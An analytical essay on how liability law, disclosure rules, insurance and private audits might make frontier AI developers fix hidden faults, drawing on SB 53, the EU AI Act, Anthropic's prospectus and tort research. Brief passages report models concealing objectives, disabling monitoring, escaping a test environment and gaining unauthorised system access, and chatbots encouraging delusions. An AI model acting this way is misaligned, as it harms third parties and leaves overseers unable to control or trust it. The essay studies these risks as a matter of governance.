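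Keeping incident reports confidential may make companies franker, and publishing a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape. But customers, insurers and investors, who set prices, won't see confidential reports. There are so few frontier developers that an anonymous summary will either reveal which company it describes or be too vague for an insurer to know whom to charge more. Victims may still be able to get the reports, since an exemption from public-records requests doesn't by itself stop them from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit.

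The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* points out that regulators will often have to rely on employees to learn that a developer has kept something from them. California's act forbids developers to silence or punish employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and report back monthly on how they are handling each one. However, these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a fault must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and New York's act leaves all employees to rely on the same kind of law.

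The penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the fines don't apply to them.

SB 53 requires little of the developer in the worked example. The developer found the fault in a model it was already selling, and nobody has been hurt. Unless the model has deceived the developer, there is no critical safety incident to report. The public report is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and the quarterly summary covers internal use. The developer would probably have to disclose the fault only if it had promised to in its own framework, or if keeping quiet made something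 it had already published misleading. If it broke one of those duties and the state found out, the maximum fine would be a fortieth of the cost of the fix.

### The European duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than American law does and requires companies to report incidents that cause much less harm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of such a model must track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

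A serious incident is one in which an AI system malfunctions, or something else goes wrong with it, and this directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU rules, one badly injured person is enough to require a report, while several of the American categories depend on risks to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. The fines are also on a different scale. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the limit would be $300 million.

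But the European definition has no equivalent of the American deception clause, so a model caught quietly disabling its developer's monitoring would not count as a reportable incident unless this led to one of the listed harms. The meaning of those harms is also disputed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the reporting duty depends on this definition, and suggests that uncertainty about it may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems. The article recommends that regulators interpret the definition according to the law's purpose and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

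### OpenAI and its own safety framework

SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety rules and then makes those rules binding. AEI sees holding developers to their safety commitments as an advantage of mandated transparency, but a dispute over OpenAI suggests that this may be harder than it sounds.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing risk tiers for any of them.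 The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under its older internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks. That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, since OpenAI rated Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, but a much weaker one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older rules don't assess. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed that risk without publishing the results or didn't assess it.

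Disclosure let a small nonprofit find a gap between OpenAI's published promises and its published reports. Enforcing the promises is harder. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, and only if California's attorney general decided to sue. A developer can also avoid violations by promising less. SB 53 lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that gets into trouble over a detailed promise has good reason to make the next one vague. New York's act at least requires developers to describe their methods "in detail".

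Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful about the general approach. They think governments risk entrenching the wrong policies if they write rules too early and leaving people exposed if they write them too late. SB 53 is supposed to reduce both risks by producing evidence. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

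The report's contributors call the law a critical first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much will also depend on which companies officials decide to cover, how much detail they demand in frameworks, and which incident reports they deal with first. The contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, but not all of them are disinterested. Since working on the report, one has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

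The OpenAI dispute supports their emphasis on checking. SB 53 currently gives the state a lot of information but little power to verify it, a gap that Illinois hopes to fill with audits.

### What investors learn

American securities law already requires companies to describe the main risks to their business before they sell shares to the public, so investors do not need a new law to demand information about misalignment. The fullest example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October ahead of its stock market listing. The risk section takes up more than 90 pages, about a third of the document, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

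Some of the warnings concern latent misalignment. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic's models also write much of its code and do some of its safety research, and the company warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company calls its safeguards "incomplete". Anthropic also says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

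The prospectus also describes past incidents. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to take administrator control and then looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

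Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger considerably, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. They can both be right, since the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild beside the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A warning that something "could" happen gives investors no probability to work with.

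Companies pay more for misleading investors than for breaking SB 53. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is, in effect, strictly liable. Investors can recover up to the amount they lost relative to the offering price, unless the company shows that something else caused the shares to fall. For statements made after the offering, shareholders usually rely on Rule 10b-5, a fraud rule that requires them to show that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly.

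Shareholders can also sue a company for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the bug and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this. Alphabet later settled for $350 million, which is 350 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

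The money went to shareholders, however, not to the users whose data the bug had exposed. Securities law also requires disclosure only of facts that matter to a reasonable investor, who would weigh a possible loss by its size and probability. In the worked example, full liability would give the fault an expected cost of $200 million, or 0.02% of the value of a $1 trillion company, and shareholders might reasonably ignore it. Without liability, the company's expected cost would be $5 million in lost sales, and shareholders would have even less reason to ask about the fault.

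## The case for relying on existing law, prior rules or outside audits

In the United States, strict liability and compulsory insurance for frontier developers are still proposals, and the disclosure laws that have passed carry small fines. Some members of the Trump administration see no need for new laws, because people harmed by AI can already sue. Some legal scholars want officials to set safety rules that developers must meet before they release a model. A third group wants private auditors to certify developers under a government licence.

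### Leaving it to the courts

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent defended existing law on CNBC in September 2026, after an Anthropic safety researcher had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government to take over their liability, which he said would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

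There is a good case for relying on existing negligence law. It already covers almost anyone who carelessly injures people or damages property, so nobody has to predict the next kind of AI accident and write a rule about it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer testing whether its model can write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The paper says that a careless developer would plausibly have to pay under the law as it stood. Two years later, OpenAI's models did escape from a test environment, and a victim could have sued without a new statute.

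Courts also judge an accident once the facts are known, while a regulator must keep updating its rules as the technology changes. Companies may find it harder to influence the courts of fifty states than a single agency. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards already carry legal force.

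The main doubt about relying on existing law is whether victims would win in court. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer has to be. The developer and the user both shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other.

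Developers can also blame the victim. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that American states treat a partly careless victim very differently. His example is a journalist whose AI agent spent $31.43 of his money on eggs without permission, after he had logged it into his grocery account. The same rules would affect a company that an agent hacked. Suppose the agent destroys $10 million of data, and the jury decides that the company was partly at fault because it had left a password exposed. The table shows what a negligent developer would owe. (South Dakota has a rule of its own.)

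| State rule | Where it applies | Victim 1% at fault | Victim 50% at fault | Victim 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | 4 states and Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 50% or more bars the claim | 10 states | $9.9 million | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 51% or more bars the claim | 23 states | $9.9 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Fault only reduces the award | 12 states | $9.9 million | $5 million | $4 million |

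Unclear law makes victims less likely to win, which weakens a developer's incentive to fix hidden faults.

Even if victims usually won, new rules might still be needed. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. The investor Joe Lonsdale had done this in an interview that Sacks shared. The businessman Mark Cuban replied that holding AI companies liable would require either new laws or working out how the current ones apply.

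Marcus is right about the logic. Bessent is right to refuse developers a liability shield, but that refusal is compatible with almost any safety rule. He also said companies can slow down whenever they want, but a company that does could lose customers to its rivals. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down and suggested that they would need the government's help to coordinate.

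### Rules before release

Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss the strengths of negligence law to argue that it should play a secondary role. If forced to choose between regulation and lawsuits, they would probably choose regulation. They want lawsuits to fill the gap until legislatures pass proper rules, and to support those rules afterwards.

They argue, in part, that lawsuits miss some harms. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference rarely causes the kind of injury that courts compensate. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous, and a company can't pay more than it has. Cases also take years, and most settle before a judge can clarify the law.

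Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that liability influences each company through its own estimate of the risk. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model, which would earn $80 million in profit and do $100 million of expected harm. They estimate that harm at $50 million, $75 million, $100 million, $125 million and $150 million, so they are right on average. Even under strict liability with full damages, the two most optimistic developers will release their models, because they expect to make money after paying for the harm. The researchers compare this to the winner's curse, in which the person who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A rule that requires certain precautions would apply to all five developers, whatever their estimates.

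Lawsuits would still be useful alongside such rules. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that breaks one risks damages as well as a fine. Obeying the rule normally doesn't guarantee that the developer will win in court, which gives it a reason to take further precautions.

Ramakrishnan has gone back and forth on how soon the rules should come. In September 2024, a few months after the joint article, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. In his 2026 article he says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and he calls for urgent regulation before harm occurs. One reason is that liability may discourage developers from investigating their own models. Another is that a company facing ruin may gamble. If a company worth $50 billion expects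 to lose a $60 billion lawsuit, its owners have little more to lose, so they may rush out a dangerous product, hoping it will earn enough to save the company.

In an August 2024 reply to the joint article, Weil argued that liability should be the centrepiece of AI policy, with other tools filling the gaps. Regulators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do. Regulators can require developers to adopt established precautions, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe, so nobody can write a complete set of rules. A developer that will have to pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for new precautions.

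Weil would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance, to deal with slow courts, and require developers to buy insurance, to deal with overconfidence. In the example, the two optimistic developers would have to persuade an insurer that their models were as safe as they believed. An insurer that correctly expected $100 million of claims would charge at least that much, and neither developer would release its model.

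Weil concedes that liability cannot address some harms. A developer may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers. Or Meta might release an open-weight model that Chinese developers learn from, and OpenAI might then rush to stay ahead and release something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, so Weil accepts that open release may need direct regulation.

Both sides therefore want rules and liability, but disagree about which to rely on more. The better choice probably depends on the precaution. Engineers know how to isolate a test environment from the internet, so a regulator can require it. But no one has a reliable test for latent misalignment, and a developer that had run every test on an official list could stop looking for it.

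### Anthropic's proposals to block dangerous models

A legislature can let officials stop a model's release instead of listing precautions. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic presented in October. As Politico first reported, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the AI escaping human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models regularly.

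The thresholds are nearly the same as those in SB 53, but SB 53 only requires developers to assess and report such risks. A power to block a release can be used before anyone is harmed and regardless of whether the developer could pay damages, but somebody has to recognise the danger in time. The word "imminently" could also exclude many risks. In the worked example, the possible damage is $20 billion, but a 1% chance spread over the model's service life is hardly imminent.

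In a letter to Governor Newsom on 15 October, Anthropic used a looser phrase, saying the government should be able to ask a court to block any model that a review finds to pose a "serious risk" (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). A bipartisan group of senators had discussed letting the federal government block a model itself, after which the company could challenge the decision in court. Under Anthropic's approach, a dangerous model may be on sale before the judge rules, while the senators' approach may leave a safe model unused for months during a challenge.

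In the same letter, Anthropic opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" that can shut down an entire model. It prefers disabling a single agent or cutting off one customer, which it says would be more effective. That would also cost Anthropic less. Cutting off one customer makes sense if that customer is misusing the model, but a fault in the model would be present in every copy.

### Private auditors with a public licence

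The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed another way around regulators' lack of expertise, which she calls regulatory markets. Weil's July 2026 essay in AI Frontiers describes the main version, in which the private regulators are called independent verification organisations:

1. The government decides what safety outcomes it wants, but not how developers should achieve them.
2. It licenses private organisations to judge whether developers meet those goals.
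3. The organisations compete for developers' business, and developers pay them for certification.
4. The government supervises the organisations and can revoke a licence if one is too lenient.

Private organisations can hire specialists and change their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. Competition should also encourage them to find better and cheaper tests.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

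Some versions protect developers more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification that would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned his proposal into model legislation.

Haykel calls immunity the "carrot" and liability the "stick". In principle, a developer that no longer fears lawsuits can let auditors see everything. Under California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, certified developers would have had a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers rely on an AI tool that makes a mistake, leaving the professional responsible. In return, developers would have to publish detailed documentation,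 including how the tool can fail.

The worked example shows why immunity is hard to use well. If victims have a 10% chance of proving negligence, a developer that leaves the fault alone expects to pay only $20 million in damages, so it would not spend $40 million on a fix to earn immunity. Immunity is worth more under strict liability, because a developer that has installed the fix still expects to pay $40 million for the remaining risk, and certification could remove that cost. But if the auditor's tests miss the fault, a developer with full immunity would save only $4 million in lost sales by fixing it. Weil also argues that immunity replaces a reason to reduce risk in any cost-effective way with a reason to do whatever earns the certificate.

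Haykel adds that an audit may be out of date within weeks, and that developers short of money may not apply for one. That could leave some of the most hazardous products outside a voluntary scheme.

### Who pays the auditor

Weil's main objection to outside audits is that an auditor has no money at stake if it certifies a dangerous model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, which put the agencies under pressure to be generous. AI developers could shop around for lenient auditors in the same way, and competition among auditors would lower standards. Weil would replace the auditors with insurers, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk.

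One reply from supporters of verification organisations is that the government can revoke the licence of any organisation that is too lenient. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and the case for these organisations assumes that they lack it. He has a point, but supervising auditors may be easier than writing the rules. For example, officials could retest a sample of certified models or compare how often each auditor's clients have accidents.

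Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark buyers trust even though manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might electrocute, so they insist on a reliable mark. An AI agent may hack a company that never bought it, so the agent's buyers have less reason to care how strict the auditor was.

Weil admits that in an extreme catastrophe the insurer could not pay either, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A legislature could impose the same rules on auditors, which would answer much of his objection to them. It could also have the government assign auditors, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

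Outside auditors face pressures other than payment. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the outside groups that test frontier models. Some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies. The groups also rely on the companies to grant access voluntarily, so a group that writes a harsh report could lose its next chance to test a model. A law guaranteeing access would solve that problem but would not remove the financial ties.

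### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will soon try a weaker form of outside auditing under an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as leaving the companies to police themselves.

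The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

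The auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of these commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may start work with little to audit against. The companies will set their own standards, whereas in Hadfield's scheme the government sets the goals.

Auditors have complained about the lack of rules for their work. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads an audit firm, calls this a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warns that firms that audit properly need protection from being undercut by those that don't. Both would probably gain business from stricter rules, but they know their market, and they expect the same kind of competition that Weil does.

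### Where the proposals conflict

Most of these tools can work together. Safety rules give courts a minimum standard of care, and disclosure gives victims evidence. An insurer could hire the same specialists as a verification organisation, and Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act would be enough to connect audits to insurance. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer that harms someone had not hired independent auditors. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors could also be personally liable. This would encourage audits without reducing liability, but it would work only if courts could tell a serious audit from a lenient one.

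Immunity is much harder to reconcile with the rest. Bessent refuses to grant a liability shield and Weil wants to increase liability, while SB 813 would have reduced it. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of immunity even for developers who follow the rules, because it would give them less reason to do more than the rules require. Safety practices could then stop improving while the science is still young. Connecticut's approach is a reasonable compromise, since a certificate helps the developer in court but a victim can still win.

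People also disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a release. The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. Weil prefers liability but came to support a regulator that could ask a court to stop a model, which is close to what Anthropic proposed to Newsom.

Supporters of liability and insurance disagree about whether to cap what a developer can owe, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear power. A cap makes a risk easier to insure, but Weil opposes one for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, he argues, so regulators can require it even if the owner doesn't bear the full cost of an accident. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI models safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest losses.

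## Does the threat of paying change what developers do?

Making developers bear the largest losses will change their behaviour only if they have enough to lose and expect courts to trace the harm to them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how companies respond to liability when they cannot pay the damages in full. In one example, an electric company with $100 million of assets could build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant even if it isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

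Let *x* be the cost of the company's precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, a company with assets of only *A* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* if it cares only about its expected cost. A company that could pay for all the harm would add precautions until the last dollar prevented one dollar of expected harm, while a company that could pay for only a tenth of it would stop when the last dollar prevented ten dollars of expected harm.

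In the worked example, a $40 million fix cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. If the developer can lose at most $2 billion, its expected damages are $20 million without the fix and $4 million with it. The fix would save $16 million in expected damages and $4 million in lost sales, which is half of what it costs, so the developer doesn't make it.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. For a developer that could lose $4 billion, the fix would save $44 million under negligence but only $36 million under strict liability, so the developer would make it only under negligence. This assumes that victims can always prove carelessness.

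A rich developer will leave the same fault unfixed if victims can trace only one in ten harms to its cause. It could pay the full $20 billion, but it expects to pay $2 billion per disaster on average, so the fix again saves it only $16 million in damages. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate these two problems in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, though earlier writers had often treated them as one. Compulsory insurance helps with insolvency, and punitive damages help with poor tracing.

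There is good evidence that companies respond to the limit on what they can lose. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied Texas oil and gas drillers before and after a 2001 law made them insure against damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Small drillers changed the most, as expected if they had been relying on bankruptcy to escape liability. Their violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations hardly changed (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Part of the fall came from small drillers producing less, and those with the worst records left the market.

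### What a trillion-dollar developer can lose

Frontier developers have become much richer than the companies in Shavell's examples. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Using mid-2025 figures, he concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could, while many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion. The Associated Press reported that investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, so his doubt about whether it could pay $20 billion no longer applies.

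A high share price doesn't guarantee that victims get paid. Much of an AI start-up's value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff, and the staff can leave. Investors might also refuse to put in more money after a disaster. But bankruptcy wipes out the owners' whole stake even if victims recover only a fraction of it, and the owners' loss is what deters them.

The table applies Shavell's model to companies of different sizes. It shows how many dollars of expected harm a precaution must prevent per dollar of cost before a strictly liable company would pay for it.

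| Most the owners can lose | $20 billion disaster | $1 trillion disaster | $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| $100 billion | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| $1 trillion | $1 | $1 | $10 |

The largest developers have nearly the full incentive to prevent any disaster that costs less than the company is worth, provided that victims can trace it to the developer. The judgment-proof problem, where a company can't pay all the damages it owes, remains for small developers and for catastrophes in the trillions. The problem is worse for precautions that would make a disaster smaller rather than less likely. A $1 trillion company gains nothing by reducing a $10 trillion disaster to $5 trillion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

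A rich company might also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell proposes extending liability to parties that control the company that caused the harm and have money of their own, such as a parent company. He also considers criminal penalties, since managers who have little money to lose may still fear prison. The prospect of a government rescue weakens deterrence. Trout thinks officials increasingly regard the AI industry as vital to the economy and national security, so a developer might expect cheap loans or contracts after a disaster.

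### Racing rivals and sharing research

Trout's earlier work treated insolvency as the main reason developers would take too little care. In 2025 he concluded, to his surprise, that it probably wasn't the main reason for frontier AI. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI, the companies they run, had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but he gives two economic reasons for it.

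The first is the race for market share. By one estimate he cites, OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Investors accept such losses because they expect the market to be enormous, and a start-up that falls behind may lose their backing. Its managers can imagine that danger much more easily than a rare lawsuit.

Suppose the fix in the worked example also delays the developer's next model by a month. The delay adds one percentage point to the chance that a rival takes over a market position worth $50 billion. That costs the developer $500 million on average, about three times the $160 million in damages that the fix would save it under full strict liability. The developer skips the fix even though it has plenty of money and expects to pay for all the harm.

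When one developer delays, society loses much less than the developer does, because a rival gains most of what the developer loses. Damages equal to the harm can therefore be too low to make a developer wait when it is racing others. A rule that applies to all developers may work better, because if they all had to wait a month, none would fall behind.

Competition does encourage developers to work on faults that customers notice, such as models making things up. But Trout thinks developers neglect precautions against rare catastrophes, and he mentions reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures researchers' preferences, which are weaker evidence than a record of what companies spend.

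Trout's second reason is that rivals can copy safety research. Suppose a new way to detect deception costs $100 million to develop and would cut expected damages by $60 million at each of five developers. It would save the industry $300 million, but a developer that funded it alone would lose $40 million. Liability would give all five a reason to adopt the method once it exists, but not enough reason for any one of them to develop it. Trout thinks public grants are essential here, and that an insurer owned by the developers could also fund such research.

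The same companies also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. Trout reports that the two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear operators, who feared for the whole industry. A careless AI developer could likewise cause a public backlash that mostly harms its rivals.

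### How doctors responded to the threat of lawsuits

Medicine provides the most evidence on whether liability makes people more careful, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable adverse events after states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability*, the researchers compared the change in patient safety in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with the change in states that had not, and found that safety generally fell after the caps.

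By contrast, a study of the US military's health system found no evidence that patients who could not sue for malpractice had worse health. Active-duty patients cannot sue when military doctors treat them on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families and retired personnel can sue in either place. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences, and the closure of some base hospitals, to estimate the effect of immunity. It drew on records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing.

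The threat of a lawsuit changed what the doctors did, but much of the extra testing may not have helped the patients. Developers could likewise run more of the tests that would impress a jury and write longer reports about them, which is a particular danger under negligence.

Other studies of malpractice law are also inconsistent. Mello, Frakes and Blumenkranz (2020), in *Malpractice liability and health care quality*, reviewed 37 studies and found no link between liability and avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that pooling subtle legal changes with other measures of legal risk may have hidden a real effect. It adds that doctors often misunderstand the law and don't respond to actual differences in their legal risk. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*,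 found that care may improve when the law starts to require a higher standard, but found no decline in care after damages were capped.

I expect the threat of liability to affect a frontier developer more than a doctor, because the developer employs lawyers who follow changes in the law, while most doctors carry insurance whose price depends more on their specialty than on their own record. But a stronger response doesn't always make people safer. Rubin and Shepherd associate the laws that American states passed between 1981 and 2000 to limit lawsuits with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. One explanation they suggest is that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. Similarly, some patients may die if a developer withholds a useful medical model for fear of lawsuits.

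### What lawsuits did to medical devices

Medical device makers are a closer comparison because they are companies selling complicated products whose faults may appear only after release. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and counted 37 large groups of lawsuits against 16 of them, covering 215,483 individual cases.

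The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the sued firms were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new products in the affected categories. Other firms selling the same kind of device also applied less often, though the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the sued firms didn't apply less often in other categories or file fewer patents.

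The devices the firms introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported injuries and malfunctions, and the firms' patents dealt more with safety. This is the best evidence here that having to pay leads companies to build safer products, but it is less conclusive about the reason. A device that injures thousands of people also attracts journalists and regulators and drives away customers, so the firm might have improved its next product without the lawsuits.

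Liability can also do harm when it falls on the wrong company. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials and had far more money. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market, which brought them little revenue and a lot of legal risk. Patents for other kinds of implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. They recovered only after Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants.

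The paper suggests that AI could have the same problem, since large suppliers sell to many small firms that might go bankrupt. A frontier developer facing joint liability might refuse to sell to hospitals, for example. The comparison with DuPont supports limiting joint liability to companies that can prevent or reduce the harm. DuPont didn't design the implants, whereas a frontier developer can often repair the model that its customers build on.

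### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

The most publicized AI lawsuits concern harm to a chatbot's own users. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits against the company followed that November, some of them over users' delusions.

According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

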